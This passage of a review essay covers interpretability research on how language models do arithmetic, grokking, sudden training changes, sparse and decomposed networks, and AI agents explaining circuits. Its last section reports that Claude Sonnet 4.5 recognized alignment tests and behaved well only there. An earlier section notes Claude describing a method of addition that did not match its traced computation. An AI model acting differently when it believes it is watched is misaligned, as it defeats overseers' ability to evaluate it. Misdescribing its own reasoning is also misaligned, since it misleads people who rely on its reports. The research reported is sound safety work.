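| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

Without the long waves from its neurons, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves from its attention heads, it made errors smaller than 6. So the neurons supply the answer's rough size, and the attention heads mostly determine its last digit. Removing the neurons' short waves as well lowers accuracy from 78% to 27%, so the neurons also help with the last digit.

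The small networks used arbitrary frequencies that changed from run to run, whereas these periods suit decimal notation. The embeddings of several other pretrained models contain the same periods. They seem to come from pretraining, because a GPT-2-XL trained only on the addition task, from random weights, had no such waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

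Small transformers learn waves for modular addition, but GPT-2-XL does not learn them for ordinary addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) points to how a model splits numbers into tokens as an explanation. If a long number takes several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, which is modular addition, and circles appear. If the whole answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and the optimizer affects which one the model learns. In pretrained language models, the paper finds wave structure everywhere, but whether the numbers also form groups that a linear classifier can separate depends on the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer.

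Zhou and colleagues also found similar waves in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), which they had not fine-tuned but had given four worked examples. When GPT-J was wrong, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, the figure was 100%. Such errors would be expected if the short waves work and the long ones are imprecise, since waves of period 2, 5 and 10 have the same value at numbers 10 apart. But a person who forgets to carry a 1 makes the same kind of error, so the errors alone are weak evidence for waves.

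### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) make the stronger claim that language models use the Clock algorithm. They analysed three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

In their account, a model represents the number a by a vector close to

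helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100),

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The list in brackets has nine entries, the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. With a single period, the points would lie on an ordinary helix, going round a circle while climbing steadily with a. The climbing part is new compared with modular addition, where 113 has to land on the same point as 0.

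They tested the helix by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model is computing 12 + 80. One replaces its activations for 12 with the vector that the helix formula gives for 50 and measures how much the logit of 130 rises. The comparison values come from patching in the activations the model really has for 50, and from a general-purpose compression of these to nine numbers, called principal component analysis. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J:

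| Task | Real activations | Helix | General compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations and beats the general compression. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. On three of the other tasks the general compression does better, which suggests the model's representation of numbers has structure that the helix misses.

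Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the computation through the 28 layers of GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b there, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Twenty of the 448 attention heads produce 84% of the heads' total effect. With about 1% of the neurons intact and the rest fixed at their average activations, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the intact neurons with fitted formulas made of waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance that the real inputs gave.

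Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which neurons in layers 14 to 18 make the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, but they suspect that the neurons use the addition formulas for sines and cosines. Clocks and Pizzas differ in this step, but both end up with waves in a + b, so the evidence supports a circular method of addition in GPT-J but does not show that the method is a Clock. The helix for a + b also accounted for less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that some models may combine several methods.

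### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Their method, from the 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's neurons with a more readable component trained to imitate them. This component's units, called features, often respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others on a given prompt.

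For 36 + 59, the trace splits into two paths. One path leads from features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to a feature for sums near 92. The other leads from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to favour 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which does not match the trace.

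The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Because the journal's numbering starts from a year ending in 9, the model can find the last digit of 1995 by adding 6 and 9. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This kind of test is stronger evidence than the trace, which describes an approximation of the model.

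The two paths correspond to the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. But the last-digit path looks more like a memorized table of one-digit sums than a rotation. Such a table would also be periodic, because the last digit of the sum is 5 whether the numbers are 6 and 9 or 36 and 59.

### A bag of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied all four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, the last two of which Kantamneni and Tegmark later used. In their account, each important neuron follows a narrow rule and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to properties such as the first number being even. The model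 outputs the right answer, 158, because the neurons together raise its logit the most.

Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts of Llama3-8B that do arithmetic. With everything else fixed at its average activation, these parts preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer on prompts the model gets right. Within these parts, 200 neurons per layer were enough in the middle and late layers. They then checked each neuron against a list of rules they had drawn up from activation patterns. A neuron counted as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped sufficiently with the prompts the rule covers. They classified 91% of the important neurons this way.

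Switching off all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The model often still got the answer right because each prompt falls under several rules.

They also asked why the model makes mistakes. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, which counts against the explanation that too few rules apply to difficult prompts. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the prompts it got wrong. The model has rules for these prompts, but some of them fail to activate or support the correct answer too weakly.

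### How far the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what to call the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers, or to sums ending in 5, follows a periodic pattern, so one can describe it as applying a rule or as reading a wave. The approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues found in small networks also fit both descriptions. In both accounts, attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and a small share of the neurons in the later layers then produce the answer.

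The two accounts differ on whether the neurons carry out one procedure. In a Clock, a formula that holds for every pair of numbers determines how the parts fit together. A collection of rules needs no such formula and can be accurate for some ranges of numbers but not others. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features contribute to addition but consider them only part of the mechanism. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which rules out a perfectly working Clock but not a noisy one. Each group showed that removing or replacing the parts it had identified changes the answers. Deciding between the accounts would take an intervention for which they predict different results.

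Work from 2026 has not settled the question. In July, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still listed pattern matching, separate rough and precise paths, and geometric representations as alternatives to the rule-based account. *Close enough?* (2026), from October, reviews findings that different model families share a wave-like representation of numbers, and that some models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even though they read a three-digit number as one token. It also describes an explanation for errors in long additions, in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits, making the digit wrong by one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Small transformers trained on cyclic arithmetic instead use waves that complete a whole number of cycles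 over the modulus, so a general model may solve the same kind of problem with mechanisms it learned for ordinary numbers.

Some evidence for number representations is weaker than it looks. Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a property such as a remainder from a model's activations. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) found that a probe could read remainders that depend on the last few digits just as well from a network with random weights as from a trained one, because the digits in the input already contain the answer. Finding a number's last digit in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to compute anything. Zhou and colleagues, who used filters, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used patching, provide better evidence because they changed the activations and measured the effect on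 the answer.

### Why fresh data removes the delay

Grokking needs a training set small enough to memorize. Nanda and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. In one version of the experiment, they drew new pairs of numbers at every step from about ten billion possible pairs. The network almost never saw the same pair twice, so memorizing an answer would not have helped with the next batch. Training and test loss fell together. When they trained the same network on only 700 examples, it fitted those first and generalized later.

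Learning was still abrupt with fresh data. The answer has six digits, and the loss on each digit dropped suddenly at a different time, from about step 150 for one digit and around step 270 for another. In the loss averaged over all the digits, these drops appear as a series of small bumps. Sudden improvement is therefore separate from a delay after memorization, and grokking combines the two. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the change is sudden because some feature of the task makes the general solution hard to reach. They also suggest that limited data lets the network memorize first, and that regularization later favours the general solution.

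Pretraining a large language model resembles training a small transformer on fresh data. The model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so from the start it has to reduce its loss on new text. It usually doesn't go through a long period in which it has already fitted all its training data.

The number of different training examples matters more than the number of training steps. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers to apply the Collatz map once, which halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1. The networks read and wrote the digits of numbers up to 200,000. Every run in bases 6 and 8 fitted its training set within 1,500 training steps. Accuracy on unseen numbers reached 90% at about the same time if the training set had enough different numbers, but with fewer it rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or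 never reached 90%.

The amount of training data needed depended on the base in which the numbers were written. In base 8, the network needed roughly 6,000 different numbers to reach 90% within 30,000 steps, but in base 6 it needed only about 400. The difference comes from carrying. Computing 3n + 1 means tripling each digit, adding the carry from the digit to its right, and passing on a new carry. In base 8, the digit 5 gives 15 without an incoming carry and 16 with a carry of 1, so it passes on 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A change in the last digit can therefore affect the whole number. In base 6, three times a digit is always a multiple of 6 or 3 more than one, and the incoming carry, at most 2, is too small to bring it up to the next multiple, so the carry a digit passes on depends only on that digit. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training, from the structure of the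 task alone, which bases would need less data, and was right in all three planned comparisons.

Features learned earlier can also replace data. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez kept the trained encoder from a base-8 network and trained a new decoder on 1,000 numbers, the network reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% with a random encoder. Pretrained embeddings had a similar effect in GPT-2-small. A pretrained language model already has useful features when it starts learning a new task, which is another reason to expect less delay than in a network that starts from random weights.

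Nikankin and colleagues checked whether Pythia-6.9B used a different mechanism for arithmetic earlier in training. They examined snapshots published by its developers, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of rules developed gradually. On average, the rule neurons that survived to the end already accounted for 79% of what all such neurons contributed at each snapshot. Switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so the model was not relying on a separate memorizing mechanism. A quick change before step 23,000 remains possible.

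### Delayed generalization in language models

Language-like tasks can still produce grokking if a model trains on a limited set of facts for long enough. In *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from random weights on facts about invented entities. Some training examples stated single facts, and others combined two, such as who a person's mother is and where that mother was born. The model had to give the final answer without writing down the intermediate step. It soon fitted its training examples but learned to combine facts in new pairs only after much more training. The delay shrank as the ratio of combined to single facts in the training data rose.

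Even after very long training, the model could not combine two facts that had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a combination. Wang and colleagues traced this to the circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, so the model needs a copy of the second fact in its upper layers. It learns to store that copy only if the fact sometimes comes second in a combination during training. On a different task, comparing a property of two entities, the model looks up both facts in parallel in the same layers, and it did generalize to facts it had never compared before.

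These experiments use the conditions that make small networks grok, including many passes over the same data. In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a delay in ordinary pretraining, where the model passes over its data about once. They analysed snapshots of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

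Li and colleagues found no single moment when the whole model generalized. Different groups of training examples reached a low and stable loss at different times, and performance on related test questions improved later. To follow what changed in between, they recorded which experts each example passed through. They measured how similar these routes were between examples, and how consistent each example's choice of experts was from one layer to the next. At first the routes differed greatly between examples. They became more alike and more consistent after the loss on those examples had levelled off, as test performance improved.

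These measures don't require knowing the model's algorithm, as restricted loss does, and they need only training data, unlike test accuracy. But the comparison with grokking is loose. In modular addition, the training and test sets come from the same table, so a gap in performance between them can only mean that the network has not learned the rule. The benchmark questions used for OLMoE differ from its training text in many ways, so a later improvement on them could reflect other things the model learned in the meantime. The changes in routing accompany the improvement but may not cause it.

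### Sudden changes without a gap

The best-known abrupt change in language models involves induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". In the standard design, this mechanism needs at least two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head attends to the position marked "Harry" and copies the token there.

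Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form within a short window early in training. In the same window, models become much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, and the training loss shows a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, have no such window. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier. In small attention-only models they could also show the effect of removing the heads, but in large models their evidence was mainly that the heads form at the same time as prediction improves.

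No gap opens between training and test loss during this change, because the models are trained on new text throughout. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. With fresh sequences, training and test loss dropped suddenly and together as induction heads formed. With only 512 training sequences, the network grokked. The same kind of circuit can therefore appear with or without a delay.

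*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen et al., 2023) describes another example, the learning of grammar in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. During a brief period early in training, some of BERT's attention heads start linking words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its object, and the loss falls steeply. The model's performance on grammar tests improves soon afterwards. While Chen and colleagues applied a penalty that discouraged such heads, the model did not acquire the grammatical skills in the usual way, which is better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. Applying the penalty only briefly at the start produced a better final model, so an early, visible structure can also get in the way of other things the model might learn.

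The behaviour of the attention heads is a progress measure in both cases, but one has to know which behaviour to look for. The local learning coefficient, which estimates how many weights a solution effectively uses, can be measured without knowing this. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of a small two-layer attention-only language model, and divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and then formed induction heads in two steps. Several of these stages are hard to see in the loss. The coefficient showed when each stage began and ended, but the researchers had to analyse the network separately to find out what it had learned.

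### When the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because of how they are measured. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that accepts only a completely correct answer gives the model a score of p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%, so gradual improvement on each token can look like a sudden gain in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most reported jumps on a large collection of tests used metrics of this kind, and that some vanished when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

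The argument applies directly to comparisons between models of different sizes. Nanda and colleagues had already noted that loss falls smoothly as models get larger, even where benchmark scores jump. But grokking happens while a single network trains, and in modular addition the answer is one token, so the jump can't come from the answer's length. Accuracy can still exaggerate the jump, because an answer counts as right only once its logit exceeds all others.

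The loss has no such threshold, and several of the abrupt changes appear there too. Test loss falls suddenly when a network groks, the loss on each digit of a five-digit sum drops at its own time, and the training loss of language models has a bump when induction heads form. Du and colleagues (2024) give a similar reply for larger models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size and found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value. The pattern persisted when they scored the answers with continuous metrics.

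A smooth loss curve does not rule out a change of mechanism either. Restricted loss falls gradually while a network goes from memorizing sums to computing them, and a language model's average loss can fall smoothly even when many separate skills change suddenly. In the five-digit task, one drop does not show in the average loss because it overlaps with the end of another.

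## What can a result about a tiny model establish about a large one?

A result about a tiny network can establish that something is possible, for instance that training can produce a readable algorithm. It provides much weaker evidence about how common such algorithms are in large networks, because the analysis of modular addition relied on conditions that language models don't meet.

### What made modular addition tractable

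The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give for their network add up to about 227,000 weights:

| Part | Dimensions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 114 symbols × 128 | 14,592 |
| Position vectors | 3 positions × 128 | 384 |
| Attention | 4 heads × 4 matrices × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Neurons | 2 matrices × 512 × 128, and 640 constants | 131,712 |
| Unembedding | 113 answers × 128 | 14,464 |
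| Total | | 226,688 |

Llama3-8B has about 35,000 times as many. Size alone can't be the main obstacle, though, since ARC's network with 432 parameters remains unexplained. Modular addition had other advantages, and researchers have only partial substitutes for them in language models:

| Modular addition | Language model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| About 227,000 weights | Millions to billions of weights | Isolating the part that matters for one task, or automating the analysis |
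| 12,769 inputs, few enough to run them all | Far too many inputs to run | Random samples, and searches for inputs that cause failure |
| A known correct rule | No formula for the next word | Artificial tasks with a clear right answer |
| One task | Many tasks that share weights | Studying one behaviour at a time |
| One kind of circuit, at five frequencies | Many overlapping circuits | Learned features, or networks trained to keep circuits apart |
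| Waves as a natural way to describe the weights | No known equivalent | Learning a description from data |

The number of possible inputs is a particularly hard problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a small language model that reads up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,277. There are about 127 trillion possible three-token inputs, and the number of full-length inputs has more than 2,400 digits. Random samples can miss rare failures. If 10,000 random inputs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence.

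Circuits overlap partly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features as arrows at 120° to one another. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron that passes on only positive values removes the two false readings. If the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both signals lose half their strength. This works well as long as features are rarely active together, but a single neuron or direction no longer stands for one thing. *Circuit Tracing* describes this mismatch as a major obstacle to understanding language models.

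### A circuit for one kind of sentence

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues published it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2-small, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others reduce the attention on that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

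The account covers one kind of sentence and assigns roles to whole heads, which is coarser than a formula for each neuron. A role may also fit only the sentences on which researchers identified it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier work on the same task had labelled as attending to the previous token. On 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

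### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can train a network whose parts have few connections, instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with transformers that learned to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

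Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% on the right answer) while all other units stayed at their average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

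The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote. A second neuron has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's activation, which determines the closing quote.

A different circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another applies a threshold to the average. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They also caused errors by placing an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. The long-list attack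 also worked on ordinary networks of similar ability. These predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than an ablation on the original task, because they concern inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the string circuit's main components and the rest of the network, so the explanation leaves out much of what these components may do on other text. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

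Sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so they are not a practical way to build a leading model. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with layers that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quote and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task.

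### Splitting the weights of an existing network

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary network into simple parts. Nanda and colleagues had done something similar when they split the matrix from neurons to logits into sine and cosine parts, but they knew from the Fourier transform which waves to use. For a language model, the method has to learn the parts. It writes each weight matrix W as

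W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + Δ,

where each v is a pattern that a part responds to, each u is what the part then adds to the output, and Δ is a remainder that should be small.

The goal of training is to find parts of which only a few matter on any input, while the rest can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. The combinations matter because if two parts cancel each other, removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output. A test that removed all supposedly unnecessary parts together would wrongly count both as unnecessary.

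*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach and recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including features in superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation enough to use it on slightly larger networks, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 matrices that lie between the embedding and the unembedding into parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. An average of 205 are needed at each token.

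How much of the model the parts capture depends on how one tests them. The right-hand column of the table shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
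| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 3.02 instead of 2.71 means the probability on the right token is typically about 27% lower. The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so the parts miss much of what it learned later.

The decomposition also fails if one searches for harmful combinations of parts to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Giving every token the same probability would produce at most 10.8. They argue that complete robustness may be too much to ask, but acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to the longer searches. They also tested their understanding of the parts by using it to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

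### What attribution graphs leave out

The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition are attribution graphs, which show how the features of a replacement model influence one another on a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of sampled cases. The sample contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest cases.

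To study one prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes whose origin is unexplained. To check whether the mechanism matched too, they changed individual features and compared the effects with those the graph implied. The results generally agreed, with some deviations.

The method copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. A graph therefore shows what information moves from one word to another, but not why. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

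Full graphs are too large to read. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Each graph also describes only one prompt.

### Leaving the work to AI agents

Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would require automation. Khan and colleagues tested how well language models could analyze 84 small transformers whose circuits were known in advance, because each transformer had learned to follow a written program. The language models received each circuit's location and had to run experiments to work out what its components did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned 79% of the 163 components to the right one of five general roles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described 83% of the tasks correctly. Detailed descriptions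 of the components were worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

These circuits average about two components. Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components.

Published circuits make a less reliable test because a model may have memorized them. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent's explanations of six circuits from the literature were competitive with those of experts. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles without any experiments. The agent did also use its experimental results, since its accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced more than 70% of the signal in them with shuffled data.

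In both studies, people told the agent where the circuit was. *MechRL* (2026) automates the search. Its agent learned to locate circuits for twelve behaviours and could then find them for behaviours it hadn't been trained on.

### Inferences that the small cases support

One good example is enough to establish that some trained networks contain algorithms people can recover. The Clock algorithm is such an example, since nobody designed it into the network's weights. It doesn't show how often training produces an algorithm that people can read. Researchers tend to pick tasks on which they expect to succeed, so published successes probably overstate the rate.

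An unchanged score on a large model is not evidence that the model has stopped changing or that it is making hidden progress. In small models, measuring excluded loss revealed internal change while performance was flat, but the network trained without weight decay also had a flat curve and apparently formed no circuit.

A method that fails on a known circuit is suspect. Testing on a known circuit can expose a plausible but wrong explanation that may go unnoticed in a language model. For example, fitting formulas to the logits would have misidentified the Pizza networks of Yip and colleagues as Clocks. Such a failure doesn't always rule a method out, because the small model may violate an assumption that holds for larger ones. Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, but the network trained on addition modulo 113 uses all five key frequencies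 on every input pair. The method might therefore fail to separate those frequencies and still work on language models.

An agent's success at explaining a known circuit in a tiny model is weaker evidence about how it would do on a large model than its failure would be. An agent that can explain two components in a clean artificial network may still be unable to explain 26 attention heads that also serve other purposes.

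### Inferences that they do not support

Success with small models doesn't show that large ones can be fully explained. ARC's explanation of a 10-parameter network illustrates how the difficulty can grow. ARC measures an explanation by how many surprising facts it has to take from the network, counting one bit for each yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to go the other way. The signs and sizes of the weights accounted for 14 bits, a comparison of slopes in four regions for 4, and the near equality of slopes in two other regions for 22. The total, 40 bits, plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, which is ARC's standard for full understanding.

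That explanation requires checking the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A much deeper network would need more checks than it has weights. A shorter explanation has to use some structure, such as the symmetry of a circle, and a large model may not have enough of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

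One explanation also doesn't cover all networks of the same kind. Clocks and Pizzas differ in their attention, but changing the regularization of a single architecture can matter too. Nanda and colleagues trained three networks with 20% dropout that all answered about 99.6% of test pairs correctly, but cosines at their key frequencies accounted for only 71% to 74% of the variance in their logits, compared with 95% in the main network.

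Understanding a circuit also doesn't tell us when it will appear. Nanda and colleagues use induction heads to suggest why circuits form suddenly. The induction circuit has two heads, and on random sequences with a repeated passage, neither is useful without the other. As each improves, the other becomes more useful, so learning accelerates. This explains why the circuit forms suddenly but doesn't predict when it will form.

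Failing to find a harmful circuit doesn't show that there is none. The circuit could lie in an error node, in an unexplained attention pattern, or among parts that look unimportant on the inputs tested. Even in the modulo 113 network, the Clock explanation leaves out 79 neurons. Researchers can be sure that these neurons cause no wrong answers because they can run all 12,769 input pairs, the one check with no equivalent in a language model.

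### Three routes to larger models

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues describe three ways this work might help people understand and predict sudden changes in large models.

The most ambitious approach is to understand the mechanisms behind much of a large model's behaviour and use their parts to measure progress during training, as restricted loss does for modular addition. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model is a step towards this, but it loses much of the model's performance. A progress measure would also require tracking the parts through training.

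A second route is to understand small models thoroughly and use that knowledge to recognize parts of larger ones. Nanda and colleagues considered this relatively plausible and gave the example of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had studied closely in small models and then followed in larger ones. The waves that language models use to represent numbers are another example. Gao and colleagues propose extending this approach by training a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and using them to learn which circuit patterns to look for in leading models.

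The third route doesn't require people to understand the large model. It would use either the output of automated analysis, even if people can't interpret it, or measures that work for any task. Researchers have already applied such measures to language models, namely the local learning coefficient and Li, Fan and Zhou's measures of routing between experts.

Researchers can test measures such as periodicity and effective rank on small networks, where they can compare the results with a circuit they already understand. Mehendale and Chopra tested these two measures and found that neither would have given a reliable warning.

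## Does explaining tiny models count as safety research?

The answer depends on what safety research has to achieve. If it has to reduce a risk from AI systems that people already use, explaining tiny models doesn't count so far. If it only has to build or test a method that could reduce such a risk, the case is stronger, mainly because researchers can check methods on networks they already understand. Research may also count if it answers a question that arguments about AI risk depend on, such as whether a dangerous ability could appear without warning. Results from modular addition are only weak evidence on that question.

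Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular addition network, makes modest claims for it. He recalls in *Interlude* that he did the work during time off after leaving Anthropic. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) first presented the result and listed reasons it might matter for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nanda admitted there that he had thought of these reasons afterwards and had really done the project because he became absorbed in the puzzle on holiday. When a reader called it some of the most significant alignment work of recent years, he replied that he wouldn't personally count it as significant alignment work. In a review written within a year of the 2023 paper, he said he was very proud of the research but thought people often overrated it.

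### Systems in use

Interpretability has helped test at least one commercial model for misalignment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers then used steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations or subtracts one while the model runs. When they subtracted a vector associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

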